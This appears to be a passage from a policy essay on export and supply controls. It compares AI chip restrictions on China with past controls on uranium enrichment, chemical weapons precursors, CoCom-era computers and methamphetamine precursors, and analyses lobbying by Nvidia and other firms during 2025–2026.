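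Quartz (2026) reports that three Democratic members of Congress have warned that giving weapon-usable plutonium to private companies would increase the risk of proliferation. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, points out that the United States has no mixed-oxide reactors, the type that can burn it. Lawful demand for the plutonium therefore hardly exists yet, and the government is creating it partly to avoid paying for disposal. If the plan succeeds, future officials will have to regulate companies that depend on plutonium, instead of guarding a burial site as they would have under the previous policy.

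### Substitutes for AI chips

For AI chips, the first candidate for a substitute is a chip with reduced performance. Such a chip is easy to develop because a single company can redesign the product for the whole market, as the cold-remedy makers did. Nvidia has repeatedly made reduced versions of its chips for China. One of them, the H800, has slower connections between chips, which should have made it worse for training large models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

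The later H20 had a total processing performance of about 2,370, or 15 percent of an H100's, but its memory was faster, so it was relatively good at running finished models. The distinction between training and running models doesn't separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, because a cyberattack or a weapons programme needs to run a model, just as a shopping assistant does.

Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. By processing performance, about 6.7 H20s equal one H100, so a buyer could in principle replace a cluster of 100,000 H100s with 670,000 H20s. The larger cluster would cost more, use more power and lose more time to communication between chips, but lawful users would face the same drawbacks. Uranium is different because below about 6 percent enrichment, no amount of the metal can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs, while a power station runs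 well on 4 percent. No known limit on chip performance would allow ordinary AI services while ruling out dangerous ones however many chips a buyer adds.

A closer equivalent might be a chip with one approved model built permanently into its circuits. It could run that model to answer customers' questions but could not train anything. But companies that develop their own models would have no use for it, and it would become obsolete as soon as a better model appeared.

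The second candidate is supervised cloud access, in which the customer rents computing power and the provider keeps the chips. It resembles the isotope trade, where a hospital receives technetium without handling the uranium. Chinese companies' heavy use of rented chips suggests that it serves lawful users well. The provider knows how many chips a customer is using and can cut off access in minutes, while a smuggled chip may stay in use for years.

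Renting out a computing cluster differs from supplying isotopes in what the customer can do with the product. Nobody can make a bomb from technetium, but a customer who rents a cluster can train a model, download its weights and run them elsewhere after the provider has closed the account. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the weights or inspect the training. Inspection would expose the customer's data and trade secrets and might still not reveal the purpose, because a model trained to write ordinary software can also help write malicious code. A provider could sell only answers from its own models, which would be easier to supervise, but that would not satisfy a company that wants to build its own model.

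Even perfect supervision would not resolve the American dispute with China, because the United States fears, among other things, that Chinese companies will get better at AI. A reactor operator can use low-enriched uranium for research without gaining a bomb, but a Chinese developer who trains a better model in a supervised data centre has gained what the controls are meant to deny.

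## Who supports the controls and who opposes them

The second premise of the argument is that firms that lose money under a control press for exemptions or repeal until support for the control erodes. How hard they press depends on how large the losses are and how they are divided.

### Concentrated losses

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that firms burdened by a rule are tempted to leave lobbying to others, because repeal helps them all, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. The temptation grows with the number of firms, but a firm that bears most of the loss will lobby whatever the others do.

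Let L be the yearly loss that a control causes, s one firm's share of it, K the cost of a lobbying campaign and Δ the amount by which the campaign raises the probability of repeal. Looking only at the first year's savings, the campaign pays for that firm alone if:

s × L × Δ > K

Suppose a control costs an industry $100 million a year, and a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points. If one firm bears the whole loss, the campaign is worth $5 million to it. If 1,000 firms share the loss equally, the campaign is worth $5,000 to each, and more than 200 of them would have to agree to pay for it together. A single firm would find the same campaign worthwhile if it were losing more than $20 million a year. A small market with one seller can therefore produce more opposition than a market nearly five times its size with many sellers.

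The public is usually harder to organise than an industry. A control that prevented $3.4 billion of expected harm a year would be worth only about $10 to each American, so few people would write to a senator to support it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning to the winners as well as the losers. Wilson's table gives four kinds of politics:

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread widely |
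|---|---|---|
| Costs concentrated | Interest-group politics: organised groups fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: a rule passes only if somebody rouses the public, often after a scandal |
| Costs spread widely | Client politics: the few who benefit usually win with little notice | Majoritarian politics: the result follows general opinion |

Supply controls usually impose losses on a few sellers and make everyone safer. But this distribution can change. If staying outside a control would hurt particular firms, those firms have a reason to support it. If an exemption would help one firm and slightly endanger everybody, the firm will probably get it. On this account, total lawful demand matters mainly because it can increase the loss to whichever seller loses most.

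### Chemical makers and the 1997 Senate vote

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main lobby group, campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the treaty opened the industry's plants to foreign inspectors. On the simple argument, an industry that exported $60 billion of chemicals a year should have opposed it. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

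By then the industry could not have stopped the treaty from taking effect. In October 1996 Hungary had become the 65th country to ratify it, which started a 180-day countdown to its entry into force, with or without the United States. American companies would have to accept the treaty's rules if the United States joined, or face its trade penalties if it did not. Under those penalties, customers in member states would have had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American companies in 2000, and American buyers of Schedule 3 chemicals would have needed end-use certificates immediately. The association said that up to $600 million in yearly export sales was at risk.

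The estimated $600 million in lost exports was only 1 percent of chemical exports, but it was 240 times the $2.5 million a year that officials later expected compliance to cost the industry. The lost exports and the compliance costs also fell on different firms. Officials counted 62 companies that would have to declare Schedule 2 chemicals, and if those companies bore most of the lost exports, each stood to lose nearly $10 million a year. The 1,911 makers of unlisted organic chemicals had much less to gain from the treaty, but their declarations cost only about $174 each, so hardly any of them had a reason to hire a lobbyist. The $600 million estimate came from a group campaigning for ratification and may be too high, but even a tenth of it would have been 24 times the expected cost of compliance.

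Companies also feared for their reputations. Western firms had supplied precursors to both sides in the Iran–Iraq War, and Alcolac had recently pleaded guilty in a case over thiodiglycol. The industry was still trying to regain public trust after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. A company that lobbied against a ban on poison gas would have had to justify its position to the people living near its plants.

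Firms like to give honourable reasons for profitable positions, so their statements are weak evidence that they were concerned about their reputation. The timing is better evidence, because chemical companies from many countries publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons at a conference in Canberra in 1989, when negotiators were still years from a final text and no trade penalty was close. The industry probably joined the negotiations to protect its reputation, and the penalties gave it a reason to spend money on the Senate vote.

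Industry support was not enough to get the treaty ratified. In September 1996, the Clinton administration asked the Senate to postpone a vote after Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty. Chemical makers supported the treaty at the time. Dole endorsed it in April 1997, after the Senate's leaders had negotiated a long list of conditions.

The industry's position may also explain why only chemical weapons have a treaty with inspections, even though chemical and biological technology have the same scores in Vaynman and Volpe's table. American drug companies were much more hostile to proposals for routine visits under the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The drug companies faced no trade penalty for staying out. They also had more valuable secrets to protect, so the comparison does not isolate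 the effect of the penalty.

### The Burr Amendment

Isotope producers used very little highly enriched uranium (HEU), but they got Congress to weaken a control on it. A 1992 law required them to promise to convert to low-enriched uranium in order to receive American HEU, and they wanted to keep receiving it without that promise. Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored an amendment to the Energy Policy Act of 2005 that let regulators approve exports to producers in Canada, Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands without the promise.

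Isotope makers worldwide used perhaps only 40 to 50 kg of HEU a year, less than two bombs' worth and under a tenth of civilian use. But two companies, MDS Nordion of Canada and Mallinckrodt of Missouri, supplied nearly all the molybdenum-99 used in American hospitals. If their shares were 60 and 40 percent, the effective number of suppliers was 1.9. This was client politics in Wilson's terms, because each company could expect to keep a large part of whatever the amendment saved, while the added risk of nuclear theft was spread over everyone.

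Doctors in nuclear medicine also sided with the producers, warning that the export rules could interrupt the supply of an isotope that nobody can stockpile. Opponents of the amendment, mainly arms control groups, answered that the 1992 law had not caused any shortage. In June 2005 the Senate narrowly voted to remove the amendment, but the House had passed it, and the negotiators who merged the two bills kept it.

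The exemption did not last. The amendment ordered a National Academies study and defined conversion as feasible if it raised costs by less than 10 percent. In 2009 the study estimated that most large producers would fall below that limit. The producers had gained time, but they had also agreed to a test that could go against them. In a law signed in January 2013, Congress ended the exports and offered money to companies that would make the isotope in the United States without HEU, so conversion now also had a small group of companies that stood to gain from it.

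In these two cases, market size did not predict whether an industry would support controls. The large industry supported a control because the treaty's designers had made staying outside expensive for particular firms. The tiny industry weakened one because two firms would collect most of the gain. Size may still matter, since a chemical industry facing losses as large as Nvidia's might have behaved very differently.

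### The Diffusion Rule and the H20 in 2025

Under Olson's theory, chip controls should face unusually strong opposition because the market is huge and one seller, Nvidia, dominates it. Nvidia won two early victories against the controls in 2025.

The first dispute was over the Diffusion Rule, which limited chip sales to most of the world. The rule threatened Nvidia's sales, Oracle's plans for data centres abroad and the ambitions of dozens of governments. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to comply. President Trump was in the Gulf that week, promoting chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that the rule would have limited. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department justified the decision by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy, and did not discuss the dangerous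 uses the rule was meant to prevent.

Commercial interests and diplomacy explain most of this change. There had been no scandal, and the rivalry with China had not eased. But a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's rule anyway. The rule was also too new to have gained supporters, whereas members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had built their trade around the treaty by the time anyone could have proposed leaving.

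The second victory followed a defeat in April 2025, when the same administration restricted the H20, which brought in about 10 percent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter. The company's size did not prevent the restriction. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model had alarmed Washington in January, and that when the administration asked for advice on AI policy in March, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware.

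By July the administration had reversed itself. Phenomenal World attributes the change to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chip designs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick in protest, arguing that the sales endangered America's military edge.

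China also had bargaining power because it had restricted exports of rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and weapons makers need. Lutnick linked the H20 decision to a deal that restored those exports. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much the lobbying and the magnets each mattered. Nvidia's potential sales were as large in April as in July, so market size cannot explain why the same officials reversed their decision three months later.

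### American buyers and the H200

The next dispute had organised interests on both sides. American cloud companies and AI developers wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, and sales abroad might leave fewer for them. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and Nvidia opposed it.

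Congress left the measure out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House backing. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

If Banks is right about the amount, the campaign cost little compared with the sales at stake. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate. If half of that is profit, a $5 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the chance of keeping one year's sales by about a tenth of a percentage point. The legal right to buy first that the act offered American buyers was worth less to them than the Chinese market was to Nvidia, because they already received most of Nvidia's chips and could often outbid foreign customers.

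In the same week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule gave the American buyers part of what they had wanted from Congress by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. The 25 percent tariff on the chips also gave the US government a financial interest in the trade. On quarterly sales of $2.4 billion, it would bring in about $600 million.

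Gupta and Reddie argue that nothing constrained this reversal because officials had never defined the "weaponization" of AI that the controls were supposed to prevent. The debate became a negotiation over industrial interests, and negotiators moved the performance threshold to wherever they wanted it. A clear definition would probably help, since the IAEA's significant quantities and the Convention's ban on weapons use have survived many trade disputes. But a definition would not be enough on its own. Congress relaxed HEU export controls in the Burr Amendment even though it knew the material could be used in weapons.

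Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) identifies a further problem that both camps in Washington overlook. Allied governments and suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan plan around American policy, and they cannot do so when the White House relaxes controls while Congress works to tighten them.

### The tightening of November 2026

The executive branch changed direction again on 16 November 2026, when it issued the rule on remote access and five countries. Nvidia's sales were at a record high, so a theory based on market size alone would predict the opposite.

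*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Megaspeed allegations. Reporters had alleged that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, passed some of its Nvidia chips on to China. Nvidia could not fully account for the company's chips.

The scandal also affected the regulator, the Commerce Department, which was "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had turned a blind eye to smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). As a second explanation, the article says that Trump was leaving that day for a trip that included a meeting with President Xi, and that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings.

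The scandal better explains the timing. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years, and Trump's earlier dealings with Xi had not led to a rule against it. Rivalry with China explains why a story about a supplier and a customer became a national security scandal.

The design of the rule also fits the theory of concentrated losses, because it lets BIS look tough while costing the best-organised American firms relatively little. American-owned companies can avoid the country licence by meeting reporting conditions, so most of the burden falls on data-centre owners in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, who have no representation in Congress. Because chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what those owners would have bought.

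Nvidia also had less reason than before to defend its sales of data-centre chips to China, which had fallen from 10 percent of its revenue in early 2025 to 2 percent. Growth in lawful demand elsewhere had made the forbidden market less important to the company, which is the reverse of what premise 2 assumes. However, 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue is still far more than any lobbying campaign costs.

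### Huang before the Senate

Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 as the only witness. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the written testimony, Huang argued for wide sales, saying that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that Americans get the most advanced chips first and can buy more of them than any other country. Huang also promised to obey whatever policy the government chose.

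The argument has some force because customers who build their software around Nvidia's chips are slow to switch, so sales abroad can give the United States lasting influence. But it also applies to customers whose computing power Washington wants to limit, and it doesn't establish how old a chip must be before it is safe to sell. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang defended selling older generations to China with the government's permission, and that Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called this position "totally unacceptable".

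When the committee's chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, questioned him, Huang conceded with regret that smugglers were moving computers built with Nvidia chips, Mollman and Feldman report. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of diversion. In his new account, the leaks happen further down the supply chain, after Nvidia has sold its chips to computer makers. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out Nvidia chips, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang replied that these users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem.

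This defence is consistent with the Supermicro indictment, in which the alleged diversion began at a server maker. It also suits Nvidia, because it shifts responsibility to firms Nvidia does not control. Nvidia has started to use the influence it does have. Faisal reports that three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The location software Nvidia announced a year earlier had been optional.

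Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, argued for tighter limits, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), a commentator's partial transcript. She said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some of them to Chinese military companies, and that Huang had lied about smuggling. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military does not buy its chips. That statement and Warren's claim about military companies could both be true, because the Pentagon's official list of "Chinese military companies" includes mainly commercial firms such as Tencent.

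Warren also made a political version of the concentrated-losses argument. She said Nvidia had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration and pledged $25 million for a White House ballroom, and that Huang "sure got what he wanted". Huang confirmed the inaugural donation, as far as he could recall, but denied paying $1 million for a dinner with the president. Donations on this scale show that Nvidia sought access, but not that the money changed a decision. The administration still restricted the H20 a few months after the inauguration.

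Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, spoke for American buyers, asking why Nvidia had sold chips to Megaspeed when American companies were demanding more. Huang answered that America was a large part of the world market but not all of it, according to Decoding Fox News. That is true but hard to reconcile with a promise to serve Americans first. If Nvidia had filled every American order before shipping abroad, it would have had few chips to sell to a new Singaporean company in a year of shortage. Huang's principle seems to mean that Americans get the newest models and the largest share, which is a weaker commitment than the GAIN AI Act would have imposed.

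Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wanted the route to China closed permanently. He asked whether Americans could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang "I don't believe a single word that you say" and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December.

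Nvidia still has the president's support. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was away from the company, and a Justice Department official told them that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Trump posted during the hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to carry on if it found nothing important.

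### Market size, scandal and rivalry

The executive branch made five large changes to chip controls between April 2025 and November 2026. Each revenue figure is for the quarter in which the change was made or the last quarter completed before it.

| Change | Direction | Nvidia's quarterly revenue | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Tighter | $44 billion | Rivalry with China |
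| Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | Looser | $44 billion | Commercial interests and diplomacy |
| H20 allowed again, July 2025 | Looser | $47 billion | Nvidia's lobbying and bargaining with China |
| H200 opened, December 2025 to January 2026 | Looser | $57 billion | Commercial interests |
| Remote access and five countries, November 2026 | Tighter | $116 billion | Scandal |

Revenue rose and rivalry with China was intense throughout the period, but policy both tightened and loosened. Neither market size nor rivalry can therefore explain the changes alone. Market size seems to affect how hard Nvidia lobbies and how easily it gets officials to listen. Whether the lobbying succeeds depends on what else the president wants from China and whether the public is paying attention.

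Five decisions by one administration are a small sample, and a different president might have responded differently to the same pressures. Still, these decisions are evidence against the idea that a large market steadily weakens a control. Chip controls have been unstable, but they can tighten as well as loosen.

### Bills before Congress

Congress is close to writing some of the controls into law. Three bills are due to go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

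| Bill | Main provisions | Organised opposition |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of chips of the Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restricts remote access | US technology industry groups |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad; exporters must report diversion | Information Technology Industry Council |
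| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; gives allies 150 days to match the rules | US industry groups and the Dutch government, on behalf of ASML |

These bills had support before the scandal. A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan to include all three measures (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

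In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to leave out the Chip Security Act, arguing that tracking would make foreign customers think American products "cannot be trusted". Roll Call names Anthropic as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying. Both Anthropic and OpenAI might gain if Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so commercial interest alone does not predict which side an AI developer takes.

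Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, first signalled support for the bills on the morning of the Huang hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and that only Scott's approval was still needed. The final text was due within days. In early December, Congress had yet to pass the defense bill and send it to the president.

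Rivalry with China had therefore produced a majority before most people had heard of Megaspeed, and the scandal made that majority harder to block. A year earlier Nvidia had kept similar language out of the defence bill, but this time Huang seems to have stopped resisting. At the hearing, Banks asked, "Now you're saying you're for it?" Huang did not recall the comment, according to Faisal.

The public appears to agree with the senators. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57 percent of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. Asked about priorities, 64 percent chose keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI, and 24 percent chose letting American firms sell abroad. These figures do not measure how much people care, which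 is what the public lacks in Olson's theory. The hearing supplied some of the missing attention.

The terms of the bills help to explain why resistance weakened. By default, BIS already refuses licences to sell Blackwell chips to China, because a B200's processing performance is well above the limit for case-by-case review. The ban would therefore cost Nvidia little compared with current policy, although it would end the company's hope of a better deal from the president. The H200 would remain eligible for licences. Sellers facing large, concentrated losses still obtained concessions, even with the politics against them. ASML has more to lose than Nvidia, because it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China. An earlier version of the MATCH Act banned it from servicing restricted machines there, but negotiators softened the bill so that the company could ask for American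 permission.

A law would make the controls harder to loosen. BIS opened H200 sales by publishing a rule, but only Congress could repeal a ban that it had passed. However, the AI OVERWATCH Act guarantees its ban for only 18 months. If the president signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban began at once, that period would end in June 2028. Supporters who wanted to keep the ban would then have to win support for it again, perhaps without a scandal to help them and at a time when Nvidia could call its Blackwell chips a previous generation.

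## How denied demand pays for new suppliers

If Congress bans sales of Blackwell chips to China, Chinese chipmakers can count on at least 18 months in which Nvidia cannot lawfully sell its best products in their home market. That certainty is worth money because companies that can't buy from Nvidia still want chips and will pay anyone else who can supply them. If a control blocks enough purchases, the buyers' money can fund a rival industry that the control doesn't cover.

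The argument under test leaves out this mechanism, which leads to the same conclusion. Unlike lobbying, it can make a control fail even when the seller's own government stays fully committed to it.

### The entry condition

A new supplier can expect to recover its investment if:

mQ/r + S > F

Q is the yearly sales that the control denies, and m is the margin, the share of each sale left after running costs. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require, S is any subsidy, and F is the fixed cost of entry, such as research and factories. Dividing a perpetual yearly profit by r gives its value today.

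With a 40 percent margin and a 10 percent discount rate, each dollar of yearly denied sales supports $4 of investment. The sum falls quickly under less generous assumptions:

| Assumption | $50 million of denied sales a year | $20 billion of denied sales a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% margin, sales start at once | $200 million | $80 billion |
| 20% margin | $100 million | $40 billion |
| Sales start ten years late | $77 million | $31 billion |
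| Each year, a 20% chance that the control ends and the old supplier returns | $67 million | $27 billion |

An advanced chip factory can cost $20 billion. In every row, the larger market could pay for one and the smaller market could not.

The last row is awkward for American policy because a firm commitment to a control makes entry more attractive. Entrants needn't fear the old supplier's return. Washington's reversals on chips may have discouraged Chinese investors from funding new suppliers.

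Q counts only denied sales, so a good can have an enormous lawful market and still have too little denied demand to attract new suppliers. Herbicide makers, for example, can buy all the phosphorus trichloride they want, and the few buyers the rules exclude would not buy enough to support a chemical plant. Denied demand mainly threatens controls that exclude buyers with ordinary commercial needs, as the chip rules do.

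### Enrichment after 1974

For most of the 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium for power reactors outside the Soviet bloc. It charged only enough to recover its costs and used its position to make buyers accept inspections.

In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, stopped signing long-term contracts because it was running out of capacity, not for security reasons. According to GAO, signed contracts and pending requests covered 364,000 megawatts of reactors, while the plants could supply about 320,000. In August the commission gave standard contracts to all 15 American applicants and 33 foreign ones. It offered the other 45 foreign applicants contracts that depended on regulators approving plutonium as reactor fuel, though President Nixon promised to supply them in any case. The commission then closed its order books for four years.

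The unmet demand was too small to pay for a new plant. Fuel for 44,000 megawatts takes about 4.4 million SWU a year, worth $185 million at the commission's price of $42.10. Under the entry condition, that revenue supports about $740 million of investment. But the NSSM 209 Study Group's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, a secret American review from December 1974, put the cost of a plant with a capacity of 9 million SWU at nearly $3 billion. Even if that plant had sold its whole output at the commission's price, it would have supported only $1.5 billion of investment.

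American companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The government wanted private industry to build the next plant, but two of the three firms in the leading consortium withdrew, mainly for financial reasons. Officials were considering federal loan guarantees to keep the project going.

In Europe, governments provided much of the money. Urenco, owned by the British, Dutch and West German governments, started production in 1977, and the French-led Eurodif followed in 1978. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983) report in *Uranium Enrichment*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, that France gave Eurodif low-interest loans and may have let it charge too little to recover its capital costs. Eurodif's capacity grew from 2.6 million to 10.8 million SWU a year. By the end of 1982, the American share of foreign demand had fallen from nearly all to less than 60 percent.

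Both consortia already had plans before the order books closed. GAO reports that European utilities showed little interest in American contracts in March 1974, partly because those plans were firming up. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth also cite the 1973 oil embargo and foreign objections to the conditions that Washington attached to its fuel. GAO thought the halt "may have further encouraged" new suppliers. The NSSM 209 Study Group was more worried, and wrote that the "contracting gap" was pushing customers to look elsewhere or build their own plants. GAO later tried to measure what American non-proliferation policy had cost exporters, but concluded in *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) that the effect could not be determined.

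Once the European plants existed, the United States could not win its customers back. It started taking orders again in 1978, but by 1983 it had signed only three new contracts, all with Egypt. Customers had committed to the consortia while the plants were being built. With foreign capacity growing and nuclear power expanding more slowly than planners had expected, the American plants ran at about 40 percent of capacity, according to GAO. By 2018 the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States was owned by Urenco and had enough capacity for about a third of the country's reactor fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Front End of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*.

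Nuclear controls survived the loss of the American monopoly because the new suppliers joined them. Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany all joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a buyer who disliked American conditions met similar ones in Europe. The worst damage came from A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor to Urenco, who stole centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1975. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A new supplier therefore weakens a control less if its government shares the original supplier's fears. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, are very unlikely to help enforce a control aimed at China.

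### Computers under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body. Its lists of restricted items included computers, software and machine tools.

The Soviet Union had a large denied demand for computers and a government willing to subsidise production, yet it never built a competitive industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, attributes this more to the Soviet economy than to CoCom. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years within a decade. But Soviet factories mostly copied Western products,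 and by the time they had a copy in production, Western firms had moved on. An entrant also needs things that are hard to buy with any amount of money, such as experienced engineers and reliable suppliers, so the entry condition can be met without leading to a usable product.

Entry was much cheaper for companies that already made the controlled good. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba sold advanced milling machines to the Soviets, who used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. Neither Toshiba nor the French firms had to build a factory, so F was close to zero and a single order could justify breaking the rules. Members also asked CoCom for permission to sell controlled goods, and the exceptions numbered in the thousands each year during the 1970s.

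Computers, by contrast, outgrew their limits because Western offices and households bought so many that manufacturers could afford to make each generation much faster. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still defending controls on personal computers that, as the Economist put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

After CoCom closed, the United States kept its own speed limits on computer exports, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. In 1996 the limit for military buyers in countries such as Russia and China was 2,000. Apple's new desktop computer exceeded it in 1999, and Apple advertised the machine as a weapon. President Clinton raised the limits several times, and in 2002 President George W. Bush set a new limit of 190,000, or 95 times the 1996 figure.

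Lawful buyers paid for this progress. A large lawful market can therefore undo a control without any new supplier if the control sets a fixed performance threshold and ordinary products keep improving. Today's chip rules use such thresholds. Officials can raise them as products improve, as they did in the 1990s, but each increase also lets restricted buyers get faster machines.

CoCom still seems to have caused some delay. A former head of the Pentagon's export control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

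### Methamphetamine precursors

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that seem to have supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 percent, admissions for treatment by 35 percent, and methamphetamine use among people arrested by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

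The price was back to its old level within four months. Purity and hospital admissions had nearly recovered within eighteen.

Dobkin and Nicosia call this possibly the agency's greatest success against the supply of a major drug and attribute it to the "highly concentrated input supply market", as quoted in the blog post *It's hard to change a market*. Concentration explains why closing two companies had such a large effect, but the effect was brief because new suppliers didn't need to build factories. Drug makers in several countries already produced ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for cold remedies. A new supplier only needed a way to divert some of that output, and methamphetamine makers could pay well for it because drug prices had tripled.

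Later restrictions on cold medicines reduced small-scale production more than drug use. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that adopted limits at different times and estimated that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. They found no evidence that consumption changed. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied laws that made pseudoephedrine available only on prescription and found no effect on methamphetamine prices. They suggested that production may have moved to other states.

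Much methamphetamine production moved to Mexico, which banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. Large producers there switched to a recipe based on phenyl-2-propanone, which they can make from several industrial chemicals. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* describes Mexican methamphetamine as cheap, pure and potent, and most of the users interviewed for it thought the drug was clearly better than cocaine. The share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past year rose by 195 percent between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. The controls did not necessarily cause this rise, since many things affect drug use, but they did not prevent it. Prices have been falling in New Zealand, where The Spinoff's *The price of meth has been plunging in NZ* suggests that makers may have found cheaper methods, since they can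 start from different precursors.

The switch moved production from a medicine ingredient towards chemicals that also go into perfumes and other everyday products. Officials who wanted to control the new recipe had to deal with more lawful buyers, because the earlier control had pushed illicit demand into larger markets. Nuclear bomb makers have far less choice, because a state that can't buy highly enriched uranium or plutonium has to produce its own.

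### China's chip industry

Nvidia's sales to China were about $17 billion in the year to January 2025. If rivals could take over all those sales at a 40 percent margin, they would support nearly $70 billion of investment. Smuggled Nvidia chips reduce that figure somewhat, because a company that has them has less need for a Chinese substitute.

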